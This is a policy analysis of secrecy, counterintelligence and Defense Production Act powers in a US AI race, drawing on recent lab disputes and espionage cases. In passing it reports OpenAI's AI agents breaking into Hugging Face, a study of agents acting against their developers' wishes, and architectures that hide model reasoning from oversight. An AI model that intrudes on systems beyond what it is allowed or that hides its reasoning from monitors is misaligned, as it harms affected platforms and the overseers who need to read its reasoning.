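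Nusca (2025) reports in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* that Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive), Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) oppose a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage or other countermeasures. The project would also be hard to hide, because satellites can photograph a large data centre's cooling equipment and rivals would notice if hundreds of well-known researchers changed jobs. Documents about such a project can also give away information. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) blacks out some passages and randomises the length of each gap so that readers cannot use it to guess the missing words.

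### What laboratories already keep to themselves

Much of the secrecy a government might want already exists. Anthropic finished training three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026 and used them internally without releasing them, The Indian Express reports. Outsiders therefore have an outdated picture of AI progress. Zvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could still think progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The internal models make a lasting acceleration much clearer.

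Companies also control what outside reviewers may publish. After Anthropic redacted parts of the report on its research speed-up, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Access to secret material allowed METR to correct Anthropic. METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. According to ETV Bharat, it concluded that the public report understated how much research was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A government that relied on the public report could have missed a trigger in its own contingency plan.

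### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to combine secrecy with outside review. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the company's side of the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

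On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article confused. The company began a leak investigation and, about a month after the article, fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher hired by METR to help with the Hugging Face case. Security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

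OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that they had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything the three had mentioned, and that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

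All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he shared. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

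OpenAI has not published its evidence, so nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. The company may have legal reasons for its silence, but employees cannot learn from an unexplained dismissal which conduct to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, regards this request as an early test of the company's good faith. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's broader recommendations, which included embedding outside safety auditors. Later in October it disclosed a pilot with METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, and METR reported that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

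The dispute concerned information that matters to both competitors and safety researchers. A new model architecture can be a valuable trade secret, but it can also determine whether a model writes its reasoning in words that people can read. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that a model is planning something harmful. Before his dismissal, Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to develop designs that hide it. Outsiders could not verify such an agreement without learning something about the designs.

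### The costs of secrecy

Government secrecy would add to these problems, because an official order is harder to challenge than a company's policy. Mistakes can last for decades. The 1951 act let secrecy orders stand without review throughout the national emergency President Truman had declared over Korea, which for this purpose lasted until 1979. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application stayed in force until 1975. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

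Secrecy also keeps information from people who are supposed to oversee the government. As a senator, Harry Truman led the main investigation into wartime spending, but he learned what the Manhattan Project was building only when he became president. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings on AI, but they cannot ask independent experts whether the briefings are right.

Allies excluded from secret research may develop the technology themselves. British scientists had helped to design the atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Britain then developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952. If the United States treated British AI researchers the same way, it would lose their help with testing models and might gain another competitor.

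A closed project would also give a small group sole use of the most capable AI. Compartmentalisation makes this more dangerous, since employees who know only their own part of the work are less likely to notice that their leaders are misusing the AI. The project would also lack the outside researchers, customers and journalists who might discover misuse at an ordinary company, so almost nobody outside the leadership would be in a position to discover it.

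Supporters of secrecy reply that a more open laboratory would hand its lead to a government with even less outside supervision. This argument is strongest for methods, because a rival short of chips gains a great deal from using them more efficiently. RAND points to DeepSeek, which matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, partly through better algorithms. The argument is much weaker for test results, incident reports and estimates of the pace of research, because a rival may learn from them that it is behind but not how to catch up.

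Most of what the public needs to know can therefore be disclosed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy harmed METR's study of research acceleration much more, because the evidence of a speed-up also showed how to achieve one.

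### Letting trusted outsiders in

Evaluators with access to secret material can check claims that the public cannot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six members get company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of keeping inspectors permanently inside large banks.

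Each evaluator is another person who could leak a secret. In the earlier example, adding six people to a group of 100 lowers the chance of keeping a secret for a year from 37% to 34%, a small added risk in return for independent review. Adding six to a group of ten lowers it from 90% to 85%, so a company takes a greater risk when it shares its most closely held methods. Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting which of their staff see the information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits material to particular staff.

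Anthropic still asks employees not to tell METR about model architectures, which leaves a gap in the area at issue in the OpenAI dispute. A government could fill it with a few evaluators who hold security clearances, work in secure rooms, and report to a congressional committee as well as the executive branch. Their independence would matter as much as their access, since an agency that had promised the president a large lead might not welcome evidence that the leading model was unsafe.

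Whistleblowers could report what evaluators miss if they have someone they may lawfully tell. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities. A bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the same year would give AI workers federal protection, including for reports to Congress. For secret government work, a 1998 law lets intelligence employees and contractors take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. Congress could extend that route to any laboratory whose research the government makes secret. An employee in Korbak's position would then know whom he could tell and through which channel.

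## Counterintelligence and the people who do the research

Even if a laboratory guards its machines well, a rival can try to get its methods from the staff who have to know them. Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. Inside a company, it mostly concerns people whose jobs give them access to secrets.

A foreign intelligence service can recruit an insider with money, a senior job or an appeal to patriotism. Lohn told the congressional commission that China has tempted AI researchers through its Thousand Talents recruitment programme and coerced others through Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make people living abroad return. Harris and Harris write that the Chinese Communist Party also exploits family and financial ties to China, including those of American citizens. A researcher whose parents live in Shanghai might hand over a document to protect them. Other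 insiders help without knowing it, for example by explaining a training problem to a friendly investor who passes it on.

Many accused insiders have no known link to a foreign state. *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (The SF Standard, 2025) describes a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused one of its early engineers of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. If he did, it could seriously harm xAI, but it would leave the American lead unchanged because OpenAI is also American. A government guarding a lead needs to know where a secret went, which can be hard to prove.

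### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his firm, an intern used his identification card to make it look as if he was at the office.

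Under American law, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the verdict as proof that he had acted for the benefit of China.

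In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding applied to a Chinese state-backed talent programme only after the uploads ended. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months, and two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

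More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentencing. Prosecution may deter the next thief, but it is too slow to protect a lead that grows within months. Ding was also unusually careless. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that Ding had openly advertised Google's software to Chinese investors. A trained spy would not do that, so the cases that reach court probably make theft look easier to catch than it is.

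### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own AI models to trace the device to him and had no sign that he had wrongly accessed model weights or source code.

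Prosecutors say executives met government officials in that room around the time the device was there. They also say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged Alfozan to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with spying. Prosecutors acknowledge that he may have wanted the recordings to further his own business prospects (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). No court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

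If the accusation is true, a limit on uploads would not have helped, because he could have carried the recorder out in a bag. Saudi Arabia is also an American partner, so a security team that focused on Chinese staff would have been watching the wrong people.

In another pending case, prosecutors accuse three Iranian engineers of taking processor secrets from Google and other companies. Google's security systems detected one of them in 2023, and the company cut off her access, but this could not retrieve anything she had already downloaded. According to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*, she and her husband then photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential material they could still reach, some of it already on their own devices.

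### Nvidia and the Megaspeed executive

A spy may get more from a chief executive than from an engineer. In October 2026, the New York Times investigation *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, by Swan, Haberman and colleagues, reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a senior executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Surveillance showed that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Officials briefed President Trump about a year before the article appeared, and he took no action.

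The allegation that Alice Huang is a Chinese spy remains unproven. On 12 November Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her, though the FBI was examining the matter (Yeni Şafak's *DOJ has yet to determine whether Alice Huang is a Chinese spy*). The Chinese government denies the allegation. Nobody has shown publicly what information, if any, she passed on.

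Jensen Huang resigned the same day, after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with her. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, saying after talks with senior American officials that his return posed no national security risk. The board's own inquiry was still under way, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board's Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he had not given her any confidential information and had not believed she was a spy (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Members of two House committees had questioned him in private two days earlier and left sceptical, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

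Whatever the inquiries find, officials who thought a foreign agent was close to him did not tell him. Intelligence services can give a "defensive briefing", which warns someone that a foreign service is targeting them. This takes little effort and may end the problem at once, but the target may change their behaviour and alert the spy. Swan and colleagues could not establish whether officials kept quiet for that reason. A contingency plan could set out in advance who decides whether to warn a target or keep watching, and how quickly.

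Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its chief security officer will report directly to Jensen Huang. That reporting line would be awkward if the chief executive were again the person at risk, so a security chief also needs direct access to the board.

### Vetting, monitoring and licences for staff

An ordinary employer can check an applicant's identity, criminal record and past jobs. For a security clearance, the government also requires applicants to list their foreign contacts, relatives, travel and debts, and investigators interview people who know them. Clearance at the highest levels often takes many months. Only the government can grant a clearance, normally to citizens who need one for government work, so a laboratory cannot decide on its own to have its whole staff cleared.

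Laboratories can monitor their own computers, usually with consent that employees give when hired. Software can flag unusual downloads, uploads to personal accounts or searches unrelated to a person's work. Google also limits which doors an employee's badge opens and makes engineers do the most sensitive work in rooms without outside phones or computers, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*. These systems work best when a company compares their records. Ding's badge was in California while he was in China, and comparing the badge records with the locations of his logins might have exposed him.

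A laboratory may need a deemed-export licence before it shares controlled technology with foreign staff, but not if they are permanent residents. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before the uploads began, and Alfozan did in 2020, so the licence requirement would not have kept either of them from the technology. A broader order can exclude people immediately, but it affects everyone who is not a US citizen. The June 2026 ban on foreign use of Anthropic's newest models briefly excluded the company's own foreign staff.

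Employment law limits the vetting companies can do on their own. They may not reject citizens because of their ancestry or favour temporary visa holders over American workers. OpenAI paid $3.2 million in August 2026 to settle a claim that it had favoured visa holders (Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026)). A laboratory may exclude non-citizens where a law or government contract requires it, which is one reason strict vetting would probably have to come from the government.

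### What a court must find before a wiretap

A company can monitor only its own devices and networks. The government normally needs a court order to intercept calls and messages on an employee's personal phone, and it can seek one under either of two laws.

Under the criminal wiretap law of 1968, a judge can approve a wiretap only after finding probable cause (reasonable grounds, a much lower standard than proof at trial) that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit one of a list of crimes, which includes theft of trade secrets. The judge must also find probable cause that the wiretap will pick up communications about the crime, and that the phone or account is connected to the crime or the suspect. Ordinary methods of investigation must have failed, or look too dangerous or unlikely to succeed. An order lasts up to 30 days, though a judge can extend it, and the government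 normally has to tell the target afterwards.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) sets a different test. A judge on a special court that meets in secret must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the phone or account. A senior official must certify that a significant purpose of the wiretap is to collect foreign intelligence. For citizens and permanent residents, being an agent generally means knowingly gathering intelligence in secret for a foreign power in a way that involves, or may involve, a crime. The court may not base its finding solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as criticising the government. An order lasts up to 90 days for citizens and permanent residents and can last longer for others. Most targets never learn of the wiretap unless the government uses the evidence against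 them.

In Ding's case, evidence that he was copying files for his own start-up could have supported a criminal wiretap. A FISA order would have required some evidence that he was working for China, a link that prosecutors later failed to prove.

Neither law allows the government to wiretap a whole workforce just because one member might be a spy. Officials who wanted to wiretap a laboratory's employees, as the White House does in *AI 2027*, would need grounds for each target. Finding out whom to target takes longer than getting approval, because in an emergency the attorney general can approve a FISA wiretap at once and apply to the court within seven days.

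### Why screening mostly flags innocent people

Officials might try to find suspects by screening everyone. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, five of whom are spies, and uses a test that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The expected results are:

| | Number of people | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Others | 4,995 | about 250 | about 4,745 |
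| Total | 5,000 | about 254 | about 4,746 |

Fewer than 2% of the people the test flags are spies, even though it is good compared with similar tests. Innocent staff outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the spies do. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 innocent people.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council review of the lie detector tests that American agencies give their staff, includes a hypothetical example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The example assumes a polygraph more accurate than the council thought likely in practice. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 people failed in all, eight of the ten spies would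 pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

Screening still has some value because people may confess during an interview, or never apply for a job that requires one. A flag does no harm if it prompts only a quiet second look, but managers will be tempted to treat it as proof of guilt if a lead is growing fast and 254 proper investigations would take a year.

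Nationality is an even worse test. Suppose 1,900 of the 5,000 staff came from China and that four of the five spies were among them. A Chinese-born employee would be more likely than other employees to be a spy, but 1,896 of the 1,900 would be innocent. A laboratory that removed all 1,900 would lose 38% of its staff and still employ one spy.

### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a counterintelligence campaign aimed at China. The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage for China's benefit. It also asked prosecutors to look for researchers passing technology from American universities to China.

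The department never published a complete list of cases. Reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled their own in December 2021, with 77 cases and 148 defendants. Forty of the defendants, a little over a quarter, had pleaded guilty or been convicted by then. Many of the rest were in China and might never face trial, so that share doesn't reliably show how often prosecutors lost. Only 19 cases involved a charge under the economic espionage law. About 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

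The Initiative had real successes. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet engine secrets from an engineer at GE Aviation. The FBI had learned of the approach and, with the company's help, lured him to Belgium without having to screen GE's workforce.

Prosecutions of university researchers were much less successful. Many of the scientists were accused of failing to report Chinese positions or funding on grant forms, not of passing on secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021. The government dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, who led the review, said he had found no evidence of racial prejudice in the department's decisions, but that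 grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful impression of bias.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the main study of how the campaign affected scientists, combines a survey with publication records. The survey covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

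The publication records show when scientists stopped giving an American address on their papers and where they went. According to a Stanford University summary of the research, departures rose 75% after the Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China.

These numbers probably overstate the Initiative's own effect. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The pandemic and better-paid jobs in China also encouraged people to leave. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues used a stronger design to study a related campaign, the National Institutes of Health's investigations of scientists with undisclosed foreign ties. They compared American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with similar scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations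 began, the first group became less productive than the second, especially when measured by citations. If the pandemic disrupted both groups equally, it can't explain that difference. The result also suggests that much of the harm fell on people who were never charged.

### What a laboratory would lose

Frontier laboratories do not appear to publish the nationalities of their staff, so the best figures come from conference papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, examined who wrote the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and laboratories now publish less than they did. But the New York Times found a similar pattern in 2025 among the 11 researchers Meta named to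 its new superintelligence laboratory. All were immigrants, and seven had been born in China.

Most leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions stay in them. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 who were there in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still were. Lohn recommends making the United States more welcoming, because attracting a researcher also deprives China of one. Beijing seems to value AI researchers as highly, since it restricts foreign travel by some of its own AI staff.

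Researchers who leave also take their methods with them. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The US government held him under partial house arrest for years, then let him go in 1955 to China, where he led its missile programme. Chinese-born AI researchers forced out in a purge would have little reason to stay silent and could give Beijing more algorithmic secrets than its spies do.

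### The case for strict vetting

Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists, think China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying. Their sources are mostly anonymous, and a joke is weak evidence, but the concern does not depend on either, because a single well-placed insider can give away a method that took a year to find, and the laboratory may never know.

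Strict vetting would slow research. As with isolating a laboratory, the same percentage slowdown means more lost progress when the progress multiplier is higher. But by then AI systems would be doing most of the work, so losing some of the human staff should slow research much less. A laboratory that needs only a few dozen people to direct its AI systems could vet those people as thoroughly as nuclear weapons designers are vetted.

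However, officials can use vetting to punish dissenters. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death. American courts seldom review the reasons for denying a clearance, because the Supreme Court leaves that judgement largely to the executive branch. If AI researchers needed clearances, an official who disliked a researcher's warnings could end that person's career without showing the evidence to anyone outside the government.

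Companies could also use counterintelligence to silence staff who report weak security, which would make spying easier. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers remains unresolved. Two years earlier, the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said laboratories were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government.

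### Protecting projects instead of screening everyone

A laboratory can reduce the damage a spy does without knowing who the spy is. Suppose the 5,000 staff work on 100 projects of 50 people each. If everyone can read everything, one spy exposes all 100 projects, whereas five spies expose at most five if people can read only their own project's files. A rival would aim at the most valuable project, so the laboratory should concentrate its checks there. The test from the earlier example would wrongly flag only two or three people in a team of 50, few enough to investigate each one properly.

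Screening people for what they do is fairer than screening them for where they come from, and probably more useful. Ding had an undisclosed job and someone else used his badge while he was away, while Alfozan allegedly spent weeks asking an AI agent about meeting rooms. A security team could look for such signs in everyone. It could also require a second person to approve each copy of the most sensitive files, which makes theft harder whatever the thief's motive.

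Staff under pressure from a foreign government also need a safe way to report it. A researcher whose relatives abroad have been threatened will probably say nothing if reporting the threat is likely to get them dismissed. The laboratory could promise to move anyone who reports early to less sensitive work at the same pay, and bring in the FBI to advise them. From these reports, the laboratory would learn which methods the rival was after, which it could not learn from a polygraph.

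## Emergency powers: directing companies and pooling their computing capacity

Guarding weights, methods and staff can stop a rival from catching up by theft, but it does not speed up the leader. A government that wanted a bigger lead could also give its leading laboratory more compute, and the quickest source is other companies' data centres.

In *AI 2027*, the White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. In August 2027, American companies own 70% of the world's compute, including OpenBrain's 20%. The transfer would give the country no additional chips, but it would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. DeepCent has 10%, so OpenBrain's compute advantage over it would grow from 2:1 to 5:1.

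OpenBrain would have 2.5 times as much compute, but its research would probably speed up by less than that. It already runs its most promising experiments, so the extra chips would go to less promising ones. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many chips are free. Engineers would also struggle to combine chips in scattered buildings for one large training run. They would have to rewrite code written for Nvidia's chips before it ran well on Google's.

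Suppose the pace of research grows with compute to the power α, so that 2.5 times the compute multiplies the pace by 2.5^α. The table assumes that DeepCent's progress multiplier stays at 10 and that OpenBrain divides the new chips among its activities in the same proportions as before.

| Case | OpenBrain's multiplier | Growth of the gap each month, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 25 | 15 |
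| Pooling, α = 0.25 | 31 | 21 |
| Pooling, α = 0.5 | 40 | 30 |
| Pooling, α = 1 | 63 | 53 |

Nobody knows the right value of α. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at roughly half its pace, which would fit a value near 1, but its weaker models may also explain part of the gap. The merger would also take time. If OpenBrain lost a month of research to it, that would be 25 months of ordinary progress, and at α = 0.5 OpenBrain would need more than seven weeks to recover them.

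OpenBrain could also move its own chips from other work to experiments, which would be easier. In June 2027 it uses about a quarter of its compute for experiments, and it could double that amount this way.

Real laboratories would gain less from one another's computing capacity than OpenBrain does. Futurism reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4. If the government had given OpenAI all of Anthropic's capacity, OpenAI's would have grown by about 74%, and at α = 0.5 its research would have gone about a third faster. Both companies rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so officials seeking a trailing laboratory's chips would often have to deal with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

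### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other work. He can do this only if he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under Commerce Department rules, these orders are rated DO or DX. DO orders take priority over ordinary business, and DX orders take priority over both.

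The government could use priority orders to pool compute without taking anyone's property. The Pentagon would place a rated order with the leading laboratory, perhaps for a model that defends military networks. The laboratory would pass the rating on to its suppliers, as the rules require, and cloud companies would have to serve it before their other customers, including rival laboratories. Those customers could not win damages from the cloud companies for the delay, because the DPA protects companies that obey a rated order.

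The owners would keep their data centres and receive their normal prices. They could also reject a rated order for a service they do not provide, or from a buyer who will not accept their usual terms. A laboratory that rents out none of its chips could therefore refuse an order for computing capacity.

Allocation goes further, letting the president decide how companies divide up materials, services and facilities. For example, he could require a data centre to reserve half its capacity for defence work. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Presidents have seldom used this power since the Korean War. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit civilian controls to a year, with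 a possible extension of 180 days. That limit is tight for a material like steel, but OpenBrain makes 25 years of ordinary progress in a year, so it would do little to restrict controls on AI.

### Loans, reports and voluntary agreements

Title III of the DPA lets the government lend money, guarantee loans, buy products and pay subsidies to increase production. President Trump has used it for energy projects and, in October 2026, for petrol and diesel, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title III's budget is small by the standards of AI. Its fund can carry over at most $750 million from year to year, and purchases or subsidies of more than $50 million for one shortage normally need an act of Congress. By comparison, big American technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and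 Winter-Levy, 2026).

The administration has asked for more in its 2027 defence request, which includes about $30 billion for the DPA, mostly for purposes other than AI. A separate request of $46 billion would pay for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $46 billion is about 7% of the companies' spending in one year, but it would give officials chips they could assign to any laboratory without a dispute over property rights.

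The DPA also lets the government demand information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including its safety tests and how they protected its weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 before the rule became final. A new order could ask laboratories how fast their algorithms are improving, to provide the measured trigger that a contingency plan needs.

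Companies could also pool resources by agreement. The DPA gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits if they cooperate under a government-approved plan. Trump invoked this provision for munitions makers in June 2026, and Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the project had taken nine months to prepare. AI laboratories could use a similar agreement to share warnings about theft or lend each other chips, but officials would have to draft it well before a crisis.

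### A law with an expiry date

Congress has to keep renewing most of the DPA, and sometimes it is late. Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and another from October to November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a few sections never expire, including the protection from lawsuits and the provision for voluntary agreements, but not the power to issue priority orders.

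The most recent full extension ended on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of one division of a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If the signed law kept the draft's date, the power to issue priority orders will lapse on 11 December unless Congress acts.

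A House bill would renew the DPA until 2031, and the responsible committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would probably not delay an order about AI for long, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation.

### Taking a company's property

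None of these powers lets the president permanently transfer one company's data centres to another. The original DPA let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. The White House in *AI 2027* would therefore need a new law to transfer ownership. Without one, it could only issue orders controlling how the owners use their chips.

The law on military conscription gives the president an older power to take over a company's plant, with payment, if the company refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. Computing time might not count as an article or material, and the law does not provide for giving the plant to a competitor.

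The main emergency economic law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions and freeze foreign-owned property. He could probably use it to stop Chinese laboratories from renting chips in Virginia, which BIS's export rules do not cover, although the act exempts some exchanges of information. He could not use it to take a data centre that one American company runs for another. The Supreme Court has also read the act narrowly, ruling in February 2026 that it did not authorise Trump's tariffs.

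A president might claim the power to seize data centres without any statute. Harry Truman claimed such a power in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened arms production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

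Congress had rejected a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947, which counted against Truman in court. A court could likewise count the 1953 lapse of the DPA's requisition power against a later president. But eight weeks passed between Truman's order and the Supreme Court's ruling. If OpenBrain were progressing at 25 times the ordinary rate, it would make nearly four years of ordinary progress in that time. A president who expected to lose in court might therefore still think a seizure worthwhile.

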